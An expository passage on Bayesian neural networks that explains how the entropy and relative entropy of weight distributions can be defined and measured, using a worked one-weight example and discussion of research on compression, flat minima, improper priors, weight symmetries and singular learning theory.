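# Bayesian neural networks and the entropy of weights

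## What is a Bayesian neural network, and what does entropy measure?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, instead of a fixed value for each. The prior distribution describes the weights before the training data is taken into account, and Bayes' rule uses that data to update the prior into the posterior distribution. Training an ordinary network produces only a single set of weights, called a point estimate.

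The prior and the posterior each have an entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. If the data narrow the range of plausible weights, the posterior usually has a lower entropy than the prior. Relative entropy measures how much the posterior differs from the prior.

The idea took shape in the early 1990s. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), David MacKay treated training as inference about the weights. The same calculation gave him error bars on the network's output and a score for comparing models. Hinton and van Camp arrived at weight distributions through data compression in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). They argued that a network generalizes well if its weights contain much less information than the outputs it has to reproduce, so they added noise to each weight and included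 its information content in the quantity that training minimizes. In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1994), Neal averaged over the posterior by random sampling and got good results from large networks on small data sets. He concluded that a Bayesian need not shrink the network to suit the amount of data.

Researchers now present Bayesian neural networks mostly as a way to estimate uncertainty. In *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, a review later published in Statistical Science (2026), Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) start from the faults of conventional networks, such as overconfident predictions, and present Bayesian networks as an extension that builds uncertainty estimates into prediction. They also acknowledge the field's unsettled debates. In *Position*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026), though committed advocates, call principled uncertainty estimates for neural networks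 a "long-standing yet unfulfilled promise".

### Ordinary training and weight decay

A neural network is a function f(x; w) that computes an output from an input x. The weight vector w, a list of d numbers, determines which output each input produces. In a simple network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit forms a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through an S-shaped curve such as tanh. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden values plus another constant. Counting the constants as weights, a network with ten inputs, eight hidden units and one output has 80 + 8 + 8 + 1 = 97 weights. *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* describes MacKay's winning entry in a 1993 contest to predict a building's energy use. The entry used networks of roughly this design, most of them with four to eight hidden units. Current networks have millions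 or billions of weights.

Ordinary training is a search for one good w. Given n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a target tᵢ, an optimizer adjusts w step by step to reduce the squared error between targets and outputs. Left to itself this search tends to overfit, meaning that the network reproduces accidental details of the training set. A common remedy is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The quantity to minimize becomes

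M(w) = (β/2) Σ (tᵢ − f(xᵢ; w))² + (α/2) Σ wⱼ²

where α and β are constants that set the balance between small weights and a close fit.

This formula also has a probabilistic interpretation. Assume that each target is the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/β, and that each weight has an independent Gaussian prior, its distribution before any data are seen, with mean zero and variance 1/α. Then M(w) equals, up to an additive constant, minus the logarithm of the probability of the data given w times the prior density of w. The w that minimizes M therefore has the highest posterior density given the data, and is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Strong weight decay corresponds to a narrow prior. Hinton and van Camp derive the same formula by counting the bits needed to transmit the weights and the errors, and they point out that only the ratio of the two variances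 affects where the minimum lies.

MacKay acknowledged that "this interpretation adds little new at this stage." The weights and predictions are the same. Anything new has to come from keeping the rest of the distribution, which a search for its peak discards.

### Bayes' rule for weights

Write D for the training data. Bayes' rule for the weights is

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Here p(w) is the prior and p(w | D) the posterior. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the training data if the weights were w. The denominator p(D) is the evidence, also called the marginal likelihood: the likelihood averaged over the prior, or

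p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

The evidence does not depend on w, so ordinary training ignores it when searching for the most probable weights. Calculating the actual height of the posterior density does require the evidence. The integral is easy for one weight, but for the 97-weight network above, a grid with only ten trial values per weight would have 10⁹⁷ points. Sommer and Rügamer name this high dimensionality as the reason the evidence is intractable in large networks, but the difficulty begins in much smaller ones. In the energy contest, MacKay found the numerical evaluation of the evidence "problematic" and ranked the competing networks by their error on held-out data instead.

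The prior is also awkward to choose. A doctor may have a sensible prior opinion about how often a drug works, but nobody has one about the forty-first weight of a network. Neal named this lack of connection between weight priors and real prior knowledge as one of the approach's two main difficulties, along with the computation needed to integrate over the posterior. He responded by designing families of priors that behave sensibly as the network grows without limit. The common default is still a Gaussian with the same variance for every weight. Sommer and Rügamer defend it on the grounds that several recent networks with this prior have performed as well as the best alternatives. That defense is fair if the goal is prediction, but weaker if the goal is to measure what the data contributed, since every such measurement takes the prior as its starting point.

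To predict the output y for a new input x, a Bayesian averages over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of all possible weight vectors, weighting each by its posterior density. If all the plausible weight vectors give nearly the same output for some x, the averaged prediction is about as narrow as any individual one. For an input unlike the training data, their outputs may differ widely, which makes the averaged prediction wide. A point estimate uses only one weight vector, so it cannot capture this variation.

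### One weight, 99 observations

The smallest possible case shows all of this exactly. A model has one weight, w, and its output is w itself, whatever the input. The prior is N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The data are 99 observations of w, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule and collecting the terms that contain w gives

ln p(w | D) = −½ w² − ½ Σ (tᵢ − w)² + constant

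= −½ · 100 · (w − m)² + constant

where m is the sum of the 99 observations divided by 100. This is the logarithm of a Gaussian with mean m and variance 1/100. The arithmetic behind the 100 is simple: inverse variances add, and the prior contributes 1 while each observation contributes another 1. The standard deviation of w has gone from 1 to 0.1.

Weight decay with α = β = 1 would return only m, without the standard deviation of 0.1. The prior's only effect on the point estimate is to pull it one percent of the way from the average of the observations toward zero, because their sum is divided by 100 instead of 99.

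Fixing w at m hardly affects prediction here. It gives the next observation a predicted variance of 1, from the noise, while averaging over the posterior gives 1.01, because the uncertainty about w adds 0.01. But after a single observation, the posterior variance would have been 0.5 and the correct predictive variance 1.5, so the point estimate would have understated the variance by a third.

This example is unusually simple because the output is linear in w, so a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise give a Gaussian posterior. If w were inside a tanh, the exponent would no longer be quadratic and the posterior would have no simple formula. It would have to be approximated, for example by fitting a Gaussian or drawing samples.

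### Three kinds of entropy

Claude Shannon's entropy applies to an outcome with a list of separate possibilities. If possibility i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A weight that can take only eight values, all equally likely, has an entropy of ln 8, or 2.079 nats, which is exactly three bits. If the data rule out six of the values and leave the other two equally likely, the entropy falls to ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The data have removed 1.386 nats of uncertainty, or two bits.

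Entropy is also the average length of a message that reports an outcome using the best code. According to the coding theorem that Hinton and van Camp rely on, that code takes −ln p nats to transmit an outcome of probability p.

Weights, however, are continuous. One way to apply Shannon's formula anyway is to cut the number line into cells of small width t. A cell at w then has probability of about t · p(w), and the entropy of "which cell is w in?" comes to

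−∫ p(w) ln p(w) dw − ln t

As the cells shrink, −ln t grows without limit, which makes sense, since a number with infinitely many digits takes an infinitely long message. Differential entropy is what remains after dropping that term:

h(p) = −∫ p(w) ln p(w) dw

The differential entropy of a Gaussian with variance σ² is ½ ln(2πeσ²). In the one-weight example, it is 1.419 nats for the prior and −0.884 nats for the posterior. The drop is ln 10, or about 2.303 nats, because the posterior's standard deviation is one tenth of the prior's.

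Differential entropy can be negative, unlike the entropy of discrete outcomes, because a probability density can exceed 1. The posterior's density peaks at almost 4. A flat distribution over an interval of length L has differential entropy ln L, so the prior is as spread out as a flat distribution over an interval of length 4.13, and the posterior as one over an interval of length 0.413. A negative value means that this equivalent interval is shorter than one unit, so the value depends on the choice of unit. With cells of width 0.001, the two entropies would be 8.327 and 6.024 nats, both positive, and the difference would still be 2.303. A point estimate is the limiting case of an interval of length zero, and its differential entropy is minus infinity.

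When weights are independent their entropies add: a thousand weights, each narrowing tenfold like the one here, would lose about 2,303 nats between them. For weights with a joint Gaussian distribution and covariance matrix Σ, correlated or not, the formula is h = ½ ln det(2πeΣ). Outside such convenient families the evidence comes back to cause trouble. Substituting Bayes' rule into the definition gives

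h(posterior) = ln p(D) − average of [ln p(D | w) + ln p(w)]

with the average running over the posterior. Samples from the posterior are enough to estimate the average. They do not directly give ln p(D).

Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares two distributions over the same weights. For a posterior q and a prior p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(w) ln [q(w) / p(w)] dw

In coding terms, this is the average number of extra nats needed when a code designed for p is used for values that come from q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Cutting the line into cells doesn't affect the result this time, because the width t appears in both q and p and cancels. A change of units cancels in the same way. The quantity is only loosely a "distance", since swapping q and p generally changes its value.

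In the eight-value example the relative entropy of posterior over prior is ln(8/2) = 1.386 nats, the same as the drop in entropy. That is because the prior was flat. For two Gaussians, with means μ and standard deviations σ, Hinton and van Camp give the formula

KL(q ‖ p) = ln(σₚ/σ_q) + [σ_q² − σₚ² + (μ_q − μₚ)²] / (2σₚ²)

and for the one-weight example this comes to 2.303 + (0.01 − 1 + m²)/2, or 1.808 + m²/2 nats.

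The entropy falls by 2.303 nats whatever the values of the 99 observations, because those values affect the posterior's mean but not its width. The relative entropy, however, depends on m. It is 1.808 nats if m is 0, 2.308 if m is 1, and 6.308 if m is 3, which is three standard deviations from the prior mean.

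## Why does a single trained set of weights lack a useful entropy?

An ordinary network finishes training with one number for each weight. If we treat those numbers as a distribution with all its probability at a single point, its entropy is negative infinity for continuous weights and zero for weights restricted to a grid. Neither value depends on how far the data narrowed the range of plausible weights.

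### Shrinking the posterior to a spike

In the one-weight example, 99 observations turned a prior of N(0, 1) into a posterior with mean m and standard deviation 0.1. Suppose m stays fixed at 1 while the standard deviation s shrinks toward zero. The differential entropy is 1.419 + ln s, and the relative entropy to the prior is −ln s + s²/2.

| Standard deviation s | Differential entropy (nats) | Relative entropy to the prior (nats) |
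|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.884 | 2.308 |
| 0.001 | −5.489 | 6.908 |
| 0.000001 | −12.397 | 13.816 |
| 0 | −∞ | +∞ |

Each tenfold narrowing lowers the differential entropy by 2.303 nats and raises the relative entropy by almost exactly as much, without limit. Changing m would only add a constant to the last column. The relative entropy becomes infinite because a continuous prior gives any exact value zero probability.

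A point estimate has zero width after any number of observations, even one, because ordinary training discards the width. Its infinite relative entropy is therefore not evidence of an enormous amount of learning. Observations narrow an actual posterior slowly. In this model, it takes 999,999 of them to reach a standard deviation of 0.001.

### The same weight on a grid

Computers store weights with limited precision, so we can treat their possible values as a grid. With cells of width 0.001, as before, the prior has an entropy of 8.33 nats and the posterior 6.02, but a known weight has an entropy of exactly 0 because it occupies one cell with probability 1.

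Someone who has been told the weight has no uncertainty about it, so its entropy is zero for every trained network, whatever the data were. The drop in entropy from the prior to the known weight, 8.33 nats, depends mostly on the grid. The data account for 2.30 nats of it, and the other 6.02 come from treating the posterior's center as certain. On a grid ten times finer, the total rises to 10.63 nats, while the part due to the data stays at 2.30.

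In a large network, the choice of grid determines most of the entropy. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Differential entropy* gives the general formula for entropy on a grid, which multiplies the logarithm of the cell width by the number of dimensions. For a billion weights, recording each weight to one more decimal place adds 2.3 billion nats to the entropy.

A point estimate gives the location of the weights but not how precisely the data determine them. For example, a single observation of 2 gives a point estimate of 1, since the prior pulls it halfway to zero, and 99 observations that add up to 100 give the same estimate. The posterior standard deviation is 0.71 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, and the relative entropies are 0.60 and 2.31 nats. Someone who has only the trained weight can't tell these cases apart.

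Researchers nevertheless calculate several quantities for ordinary networks that sound like the entropy of the weights. Each answers a different question.

### The histogram of weight values

The entropy of the value of a randomly chosen weight in a network is calculated from a histogram of all the network's weights. It limits how far a code that treats the values separately can compress the file without loss. BF16, a common 16-bit format, stores each value as one sign bit, eight exponent bits for the power of two, and seven mantissa bits for the digits. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025), a paper on compressing language models, found that the exponents carry only about 2.6 bits of information each, with around 40 of the 256 possible exponent values in use. *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) measured between 2.7 and 3.3 bits across a range of current models. For whole weights,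 *Huff-LLM* (2025) reports an entropy of 10.54 bits each in the language model Llama-3-8B.

These figures are useful for saving memory, but they have almost nothing to do with learning. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LCT*, calculated that random numbers from a standard Gaussian, rounded to BF16, have an exponent entropy of 2.545 bits. The largest groups of trained weights in the language model Nemotron-H-8B have exponent entropies of 2.58 to 2.70 bits, so this measure barely distinguishes a trained network from noise. Shuffling all the weights into random positions would ruin the network but leave the histogram, and therefore the entropy, unchanged.

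Training does not reliably lower the exponent entropy either. Bravo and colleagues tracked it in four kinds of network over their first 1,000 updates. With the Adam optimizer, it rose noticeably in the simplest network and the two transformers, but it stayed fairly stable with the AdamW and Muon optimizers. By contrast, a posterior should normally lose entropy as it narrows with more data. Bravo and colleagues suspect that the optimizer causes the exponents to concentrate, but the Gaussian calculation suggests that they can concentrate without training.

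### The entropy of the output

A classifier or language model gives a probability to each possible answer, and those probabilities have an entropy too. This entropy measures how widely a single network with fixed weights spreads its probability over the possible answers. In the one-weight model, if w is fixed at 1, the predictive distribution for the next observation is N(1, 1). Its entropy is 1.419 nats whether the estimate of w uses one observation or 99.

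A network's output entropy doesn't show how much it has learned, either. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells where each cell changes by a rule based on its own color and those of its two neighbors. The models had to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 rounds of changes. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so their output entropy stayed as high as possible and there was nothing to store in the weights. Under rule 15 they quickly learned to predict almost perfectly, so their output entropy was low, but the pattern is so simple that the weights still needed to store very little.

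### The spread across training runs

Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, so repeating it gives different weights. The results of many runs do form a distribution, which has an entropy. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) formalizes this distribution as the probability that an optimizer arrives at a particular function with no errors on the training set, averaged over random starting weights.

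Models from different training runs can differ considerably. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs differed only in their random starting weights and in how the training text was shuffled into batches. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, agreement between runs settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used relative entropy to compare the models' predicted probabilities. Models from different runs first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again, though the smaller models never completed this last step.

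If training drew its final weights from the posterior, this spread would be the posterior's. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, judge that idea "likely false for real-world neural networks", although they endorse weaker versions. The idea fails in the one-weight example. The quantity M that ordinary training minimizes has a single lowest point there, so every completed run ends at m. The spread across runs is therefore zero, while the posterior's standard deviation is 0.1. Ensembles use the spread across runs by averaging several separately trained networks, but one trained network is only a single draw.

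### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string and then halts. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed constant. Kolmogorov complexity can be defined for a single network because it doesn't require a probability distribution, but no algorithm can compute it in general, and a compressor gives only an upper bound.

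Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't measure how precisely the data fix a weight. A weight of exactly 1 has a very short description, and a weight of 0.4837162… may have a long one, even if the data fix both equally well. The size of the weights file is a poor substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm fit in a short program, but the trained weights take up megabytes. Given unlimited computing time, the short program (with its random seed) could regenerate the weights, so their Kolmogorov complexity is small, yet it seems wrong to say that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

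Finzi and colleagues therefore limit the computing time and encode the training process instead of the finished weights. Their simpler estimate takes the network's loss on each training example just before training on it, subtracts the final network's loss, and adds up the differences. This total is the area under the loss curve and above its final level. They acknowledge that the estimate is not rigorous, partly because it subtracts one upper bound from another. A second method trains a student network on text generated by a teacher network and adds up the relative entropy between their predictions. It provides an actual code for the student's weights, but typically takes two to ten times as long. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger than the second, so the amount of information attributed to a network still depends heavily on the method.

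Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, face the problem of the single network directly. They begin with a definition based on entropy and then set it aside, because they have only one data set and one trained model, and an entropy can't be measured from a single sample. Their replacement uses Kolmogorov complexity, but the string they want to describe is the training data rather than the weights:

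information = K(data) − K(data, given the trained model)

This is the number of bits saved by using the model to compress the data. They estimate the last term from the model's output probabilities, since data with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode.

Training small language models on random sequences separates memorization from general knowledge, because random sequences contain nothing general to learn. In one experiment, each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the data set grew, the amount memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. These are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that memorize the most.

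The result is a good measure of storage, and it is well below the roughly 10.5 bits per weight in the histograms, so most of the variety in the stored numbers evidently does not hold training data. But Morris and colleagues deliberately made their measure depend only on the final model and the data. It would be the same even if a million other weight vectors fitted the data equally well, whereas a posterior's entropy reflects how many such alternatives there are.

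### Adding noise after training

The best reply is that we can recover the missing width by disturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the predictions worsen. The further a weight can move without harming the predictions, the less precisely the data fixed it.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built a training method on this idea. A flat minimum is a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays about equally small. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, first choose a tolerable error. Around the trained weights they then place a box whose half-width Δwᵢ along each axis shows how far that weight can move, with all the others moving too, before the error exceeds the limit. The information needed to describe the weights is minus the logarithm of the box's volume, or

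−Σ log(2Δwᵢ)

The wider the box, the fewer digits each weight needs. Their algorithm looks for weights that combine a small error with a large box. On a noisy classification task that needs only one hidden unit, it effectively switched off the other hidden units, while ordinary training went on to fit the outliers. Unlike Hinton and van Camp's method, the algorithm does not require a good prior chosen in advance.

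It does require a tolerance for how much M may rise. In the one-weight example, moving the weight a distance δ away from m raises M by 50δ². Allowing a rise of 0.5 gives a half-width of 0.1, which is exactly the posterior's standard deviation, and a description 1.61 nats long. Allowing 0.005 gives a half-width of 0.01 and a length of 3.91 nats, while allowing 50 gives a half-width of 1 and a length of −0.69 nats. The last length is negative because the box is two units wide, which is the problem of units again. A tolerance of 0.5 gives the right width here, but we would have no reason to choose it from the trained weight alone.

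Scherlis and Belrose remove the dependence on units by measuring the region's probability instead of its volume. This is the probability that random starting weights land in the region around the trained network where the outputs stay nearly the same. Their measure of information is minus the logarithm of that probability. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they allowed an average relative entropy of 0.01 nats between the outputs and estimated a probability of 1 in 10 to the power 360 million. This gives about 830 million nats of information, or 27 per weight.

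This equals 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits of an ordinary full-precision number and over ten times what Morris and colleagues' models could memorize. The estimate is probably too high, because the method can greatly underestimate the probability, which inflates the information, but rarely overestimates it by much. Comparisons still make sense, since the information grows during language model training and networks that overfit have smaller regions. But Scherlis and Belrose have to choose the distribution, the measure of similar behavior and the threshold. With a uniform distribution over all weights, some regions have infinite volume. For instance, if the test images never use a certain pixel, the weights attached to it can change by any amount without effect.

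### Information in the weights

Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, make these choices explicit. They note that once training ends the weights are fixed and the posterior "is degenerate". So they choose a "pre-distribution" P before seeing the data and a "post-distribution" Q afterward, and warn readers not to confuse these with a prior and a posterior. For a positive constant β, they look for the Q that minimizes

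average loss under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ P)

and define the information in the weights as KL(Q ‖ P) for that Q. Noise in the weights increases the average loss, but it also makes Q cheaper to describe. The constant β sets the exchange rate.

If P is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance λ², and Q is a Gaussian centered on the trained weights, the best Q has a simple form. For one weight whose displacement by δ increases the loss by Hδ², its variance is

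(β/2) / (H + β/(2λ²))

A weight with no effect on the loss has H = 0, and the formula gives it variance λ², the same as under P. Because this variance is finite, the infinite volumes disappear. The weight adds no information except a term that grows with its distance from zero. A weight with a large H gets a narrow distribution and adds much more information.

In the one-weight example, the squared-error loss gives H = 49.5. With λ = 1 and β = 1, the variance is 0.5/50 = 0.01, and if m is 1, the information is 2.31 nats. Both values exactly match those of the true posterior. But with the same trained weight and data, the information is 3.45 nats if β is 0.1 and 1.24 nats if β is 10. Keeping β at 1 and widening the pre-distribution P gives 4.11 nats at λ = 10 and 8.71 at λ = 1,000. Achille and colleagues point out that the information grows without limit as P widens.

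The choice of P can matter far more than this. Achille and colleagues trained a toy model with one adjustable parameter to find the mean of 100 numbers. Many values of the parameter gave the same answer, some in much sharper minima than others. The information in the parameter was between 4,000 and 5,000 nats with the best Gaussian pre-distribution, and about 4 nats when P was the average of Q over all possible data sets and training runs. That average gives the lowest expected information, but calculating it requires knowing how likely every possible data set is, which is rarely realistic outside a toy problem.

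They accept this freedom and care more about how the value changes with β than about any particular value. Comparisons can be informative if the choices stay the same. They trained an image classifier on different numbers of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and measured how sensitive its outputs were to changes in the weights. The networks trained on fewer classes were less sensitive, as expected if they had less to store.

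Adding noise after training shows which weights matter and roughly how precisely each one has to be set, but measuring this requires the data. In the one-weight example, the 49.5 is half the number of observations, which can't be worked out from the trained weight alone. Converting this sensitivity into a definite number of nats also requires a distribution for the weights before training and a rule for how much extra loss is acceptable. Bayes' rule takes the distribution from the prior and the acceptable loss from the likelihood, which fixes β at 1.

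## Is the entropy of a posterior over weights well defined?

Unlike a point estimate, a posterior has some width, so its differential entropy is normally finite. But that value depends on the units of the weights. Relative entropy does not depend on the units, but it requires the prior to be a proper probability distribution. Neural networks add another complication, because many different weight vectors can compute exactly the same function.

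### Changing the units

Suppose we rewrite the weights as v = g(w), where g is smooth and invertible. The differential entropy becomes

h(v) = h(w) + ∫ p(w) ln |det J(w)| dw

where J(w) is the matrix of derivatives of v with respect to w, and |det J(w)| is the factor by which g stretches a small volume around w. StatProofBook's *Non-invariance of the differential entropy under change of variables* gives a proof.

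If g multiplies a single weight by 1,000, the stretching factor is 1,000 everywhere and the entropy rises by ln 1,000, or 6.908 nats. The prior's entropy and the posterior's rise by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Software routinely rescales weights in this way. Some programs store each weight on a standard scale and multiply it by a small constant, chosen to suit the layer's width, whenever the network runs. The predictions stay the same, but the entropy of a million weights can shift by millions of nats. *Lecture 15*, from an MIT course on information theory, quotes Shannon's warning that continuous entropy is "relative to the coordinate system".

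Subtracting one entropy from the other removes the problem only if g stretches every region equally. Suppose instead that v = eʷ. The slope of eʷ is eʷ, whose logarithm is w, so the entropy shifts by the average value of w. That average is 0 under the prior and m under the posterior. If m is 1, the posterior's entropy becomes 0.116 nats, and the drop from the prior is 1.303 nats instead of 2.303. If m is 3, the posterior's entropy is 2.116 nats, which is higher than the prior's, so the same 99 observations seem to have made us less certain.

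Relative entropy is still 2.308 nats for m = 1 and 6.308 for m = 3, because the stretching factor cancels even when it varies from place to place.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes used this fact in the 1960s to repair differential entropy itself. Jaynes objected that Shannon had simply replaced a sum with an integral, without working out the limit of the discrete formula. To take the limit properly, place N points along the line so that their density approaches some function r(w). A point near w then has a probability of about p(w) / (N r(w)), and the entropy of "which point is it?" comes to

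ln N − ∫ p(w) ln [p(w) / r(w)] dw

Dropping ln N leaves minus the relative entropy of p with respect to the reference measure r. This entropy does not depend on units, because r changes along with p when the units change. If r is constant, the result is the usual differential entropy plus a constant, so anyone who reports a differential entropy has implicitly chosen a constant reference measure.

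Jaynes wanted r to describe complete ignorance, but nobody knows what that would be for a network's weights. The obvious choice of r for a Bayesian neural network is the prior. The prior's entropy is then 0, and the posterior's is −2.308 nats if m is 1.

### Priors that do not integrate to one

An improper prior has infinite total mass, so no constant can scale the total to 1. The simplest example is a flat density over the whole number line. Another is the log-uniform prior, with density c/|w|, which gives every order of magnitude the same mass, so a weight is as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 1 and 10. The relative entropy of any distribution with respect to this prior includes the term −ln c. Since no value of c is correct, the relative entropy can take any value, depending on the c we choose.

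Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, use this prior to measure the information in a network's weights. They multiply each trained weight by a random factor whose logarithm is Gaussian with variance α. The calculation is easiest on a logarithmic scale, where the prior is flat with density c and the noisy weight is Gaussian. For each weight, the relative entropy is

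−½ ln(2πeα) − ln c = −½ ln α + C

where C is an arbitrary constant. The size of the trained weight has dropped out altogether. If we set C to 0, noise of about 10 percent (α = 0.01) gives 2.303 nats, α = 1 gives 0, and anything noisier gives a negative value, which is impossible for a true relative entropy.

The difference between two noise levels is still meaningful, which is enough for training, because adding a constant to a loss doesn't move its minimum. Achille and Soatto used the formula as a penalty on image classifiers trained with random labels. As they strengthened the penalty, the networks switched sharply from memorizing the labels to failing to fit them, about where the theory predicted. But they also derived a bound on the test error that includes the relative entropy itself, and they acknowledged that the arbitrary constant makes this bound vacuous.

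Cutting off the extremes makes the prior proper. If weights can range in size from 10⁻³ to 10³, with either sign, a posterior with 10 percent noise has a KL divergence from the prior of 4.20 nats per weight. If the range is 10⁻³⁰ to 10³⁰, the divergence is 6.51 nats. For a million weights, this choice of range changes the total by 2.3 million nats, though it may not noticeably change the network.

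An improper prior can also leave us without a posterior. The log-uniform prior, which one Bayesian account of dropout uses, has infinite area around w = 0. If the likelihood is positive there, as it usually is, the product of the two also has infinite area, so it can't be normalized. With a flat prior, the posterior in the one-weight example is a proper Gaussian with variance 1/99 and a differential entropy of −0.879 nats, but its relative entropy with respect to the prior is still arbitrary.

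### Many copies of the same network

The usual Gaussian prior is proper, so the relative entropy has a definite value. Calculating it correctly requires accounting for the whole posterior, which is difficult.

In a network with one hidden layer of 10 tanh units, swapping two hidden units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the output because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. Reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of one unit, including its bias, also leaves the output unchanged, since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). The 10! orderings and 2¹⁰ sign patterns give about 3.7 billion equivalent copies of each solution. All the copies have the same likelihood, and a Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight gives them the same prior density, so they have the same posterior density.

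If the copies form separate peaks, drawing from the posterior amounts to picking a peak at random and then a point within it. The entropy of the posterior is the entropy of one peak plus

ln(10! · 2¹⁰) = 15.10 + 6.93 = 22.04 nats

An approximation that covers only one peak therefore makes the entropy 22.04 nats too low and the relative entropy over the prior 22.04 nats too high. This is the largest error these symmetries can cause. The correction is smaller when the peaks overlap, and it is zero when there is no data, because the posterior is then the same as the prior.

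With ten inputs and one output, this network has 121 weights, so an error of 22 nats is 0.18 nats per weight. Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, calculate that a single layer of 128 tanh units has 1.31 × 10²⁵⁴ copies of each solution, which corresponds to 585 nats. But when neighbouring layers widen together, the number of weights grows faster than the logarithm of the number of copies. Reordering a layer of 4,096 units accounts for about 30,000 nats, but if the layer before it is equally wide, 16.8 million weights feed into it, so the correction is less than 0.002 nats per weight. Symmetry is therefore a minor correction to the entropy of a large network. It can still change which of two small networks is preferred, because missing 22.04 nats makes the evidence for a model too low by a factor of 3.7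 billion.

The missing copies do not affect predictions if the prior treats all copies alike. Wiese and colleagues prove that, under this condition, averaging over one representative of each set of copies gives the same predictions as averaging over the whole posterior. To estimate how many samples this takes in practice, they assumed that the posterior has three peaks representing different functions, and that a sampling run finds the least likely peak 8 percent of the time. They calculated that 1,274 independent runs would almost certainly find all three, and took one sample from each run. In 16 of 18 comparisons, these samples predicted test data at least as well as the same number of samples from a single long run, and at least as well as an ensemble of ten networks. The larger of their two networks has about 2.6 × 10⁵⁴ copies of each solution, but its predictions stabilized within the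 1,274 samples.

Wiese and colleagues also removed the symmetries from samples of a network with three hidden units. One peak remained on one data set and three on another, where each peak fitted the data with a different function. The 48 copies of each solution account for up to 3.87 nats of entropy but have no effect on predictions. Three equally wide peaks add at most ln 3, or 1.10 nats, but an approximation that misses two of them loses two of the three functions that fit the data. The number of nats an approximation misses is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does.

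Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, also have a continuous symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. The equivalent weight vectors form an infinitely long curve. This alone would make the posterior improper under a flat prior, but a Gaussian prior makes the far ends of the curve improbable.

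Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, prove that weight decay favors exactly one scaling of each network, but in their experiments on a small image classifier with 392 weights, training with weight decay never reached that scaling. They also trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a common image network, to classify images into 100 categories. Every pair of networks disagreed in its predictions by nearly the same amount, and they found no sign that any two runs had arrived at the same function. Networks that differ only by symmetry would make identical predictions. Laurent and colleagues treat the trained networks as samples from the posterior, which is doubtful because the spread across training runs can differ from the posterior's. The experiment still shows that symmetry is far from the only reason separately trained networks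 have different weights.

### Weights that the data leave undetermined

Redundancy joins equivalent solutions into a continuous set, unlike symmetry, which produces separate copies of a solution. For instance, if a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. More data will narrow the posterior in some directions but not in these redundant ones.

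A model is regular if different weight vectors always give different predictions and every small change in the weights changes the predictions in proportion. A model that fails either condition is singular, as neural networks generally are. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to deal with such models.

Let K(w) be the relative entropy, per observation, between the true distribution of the targets and the network's prediction with weights w. After n observations, the posterior concentrates on the weights for which K(w) is no more than about 1/n. Worse weights have fallen too far behind in likelihood. The relative entropy of posterior over prior is therefore roughly minus the logarithm of the prior probability of that region. According to the volume law in singular learning theory, the prior probability that K(w) is below a small number ε shrinks in proportion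 to

ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(k−1)

The learning coefficient λ is a positive fraction, and the multiplicity k is a whole number. Setting ε to 1/n gives

KL(posterior ‖ prior) ≈ λ ln n − (k − 1) ln ln n + a bounded term

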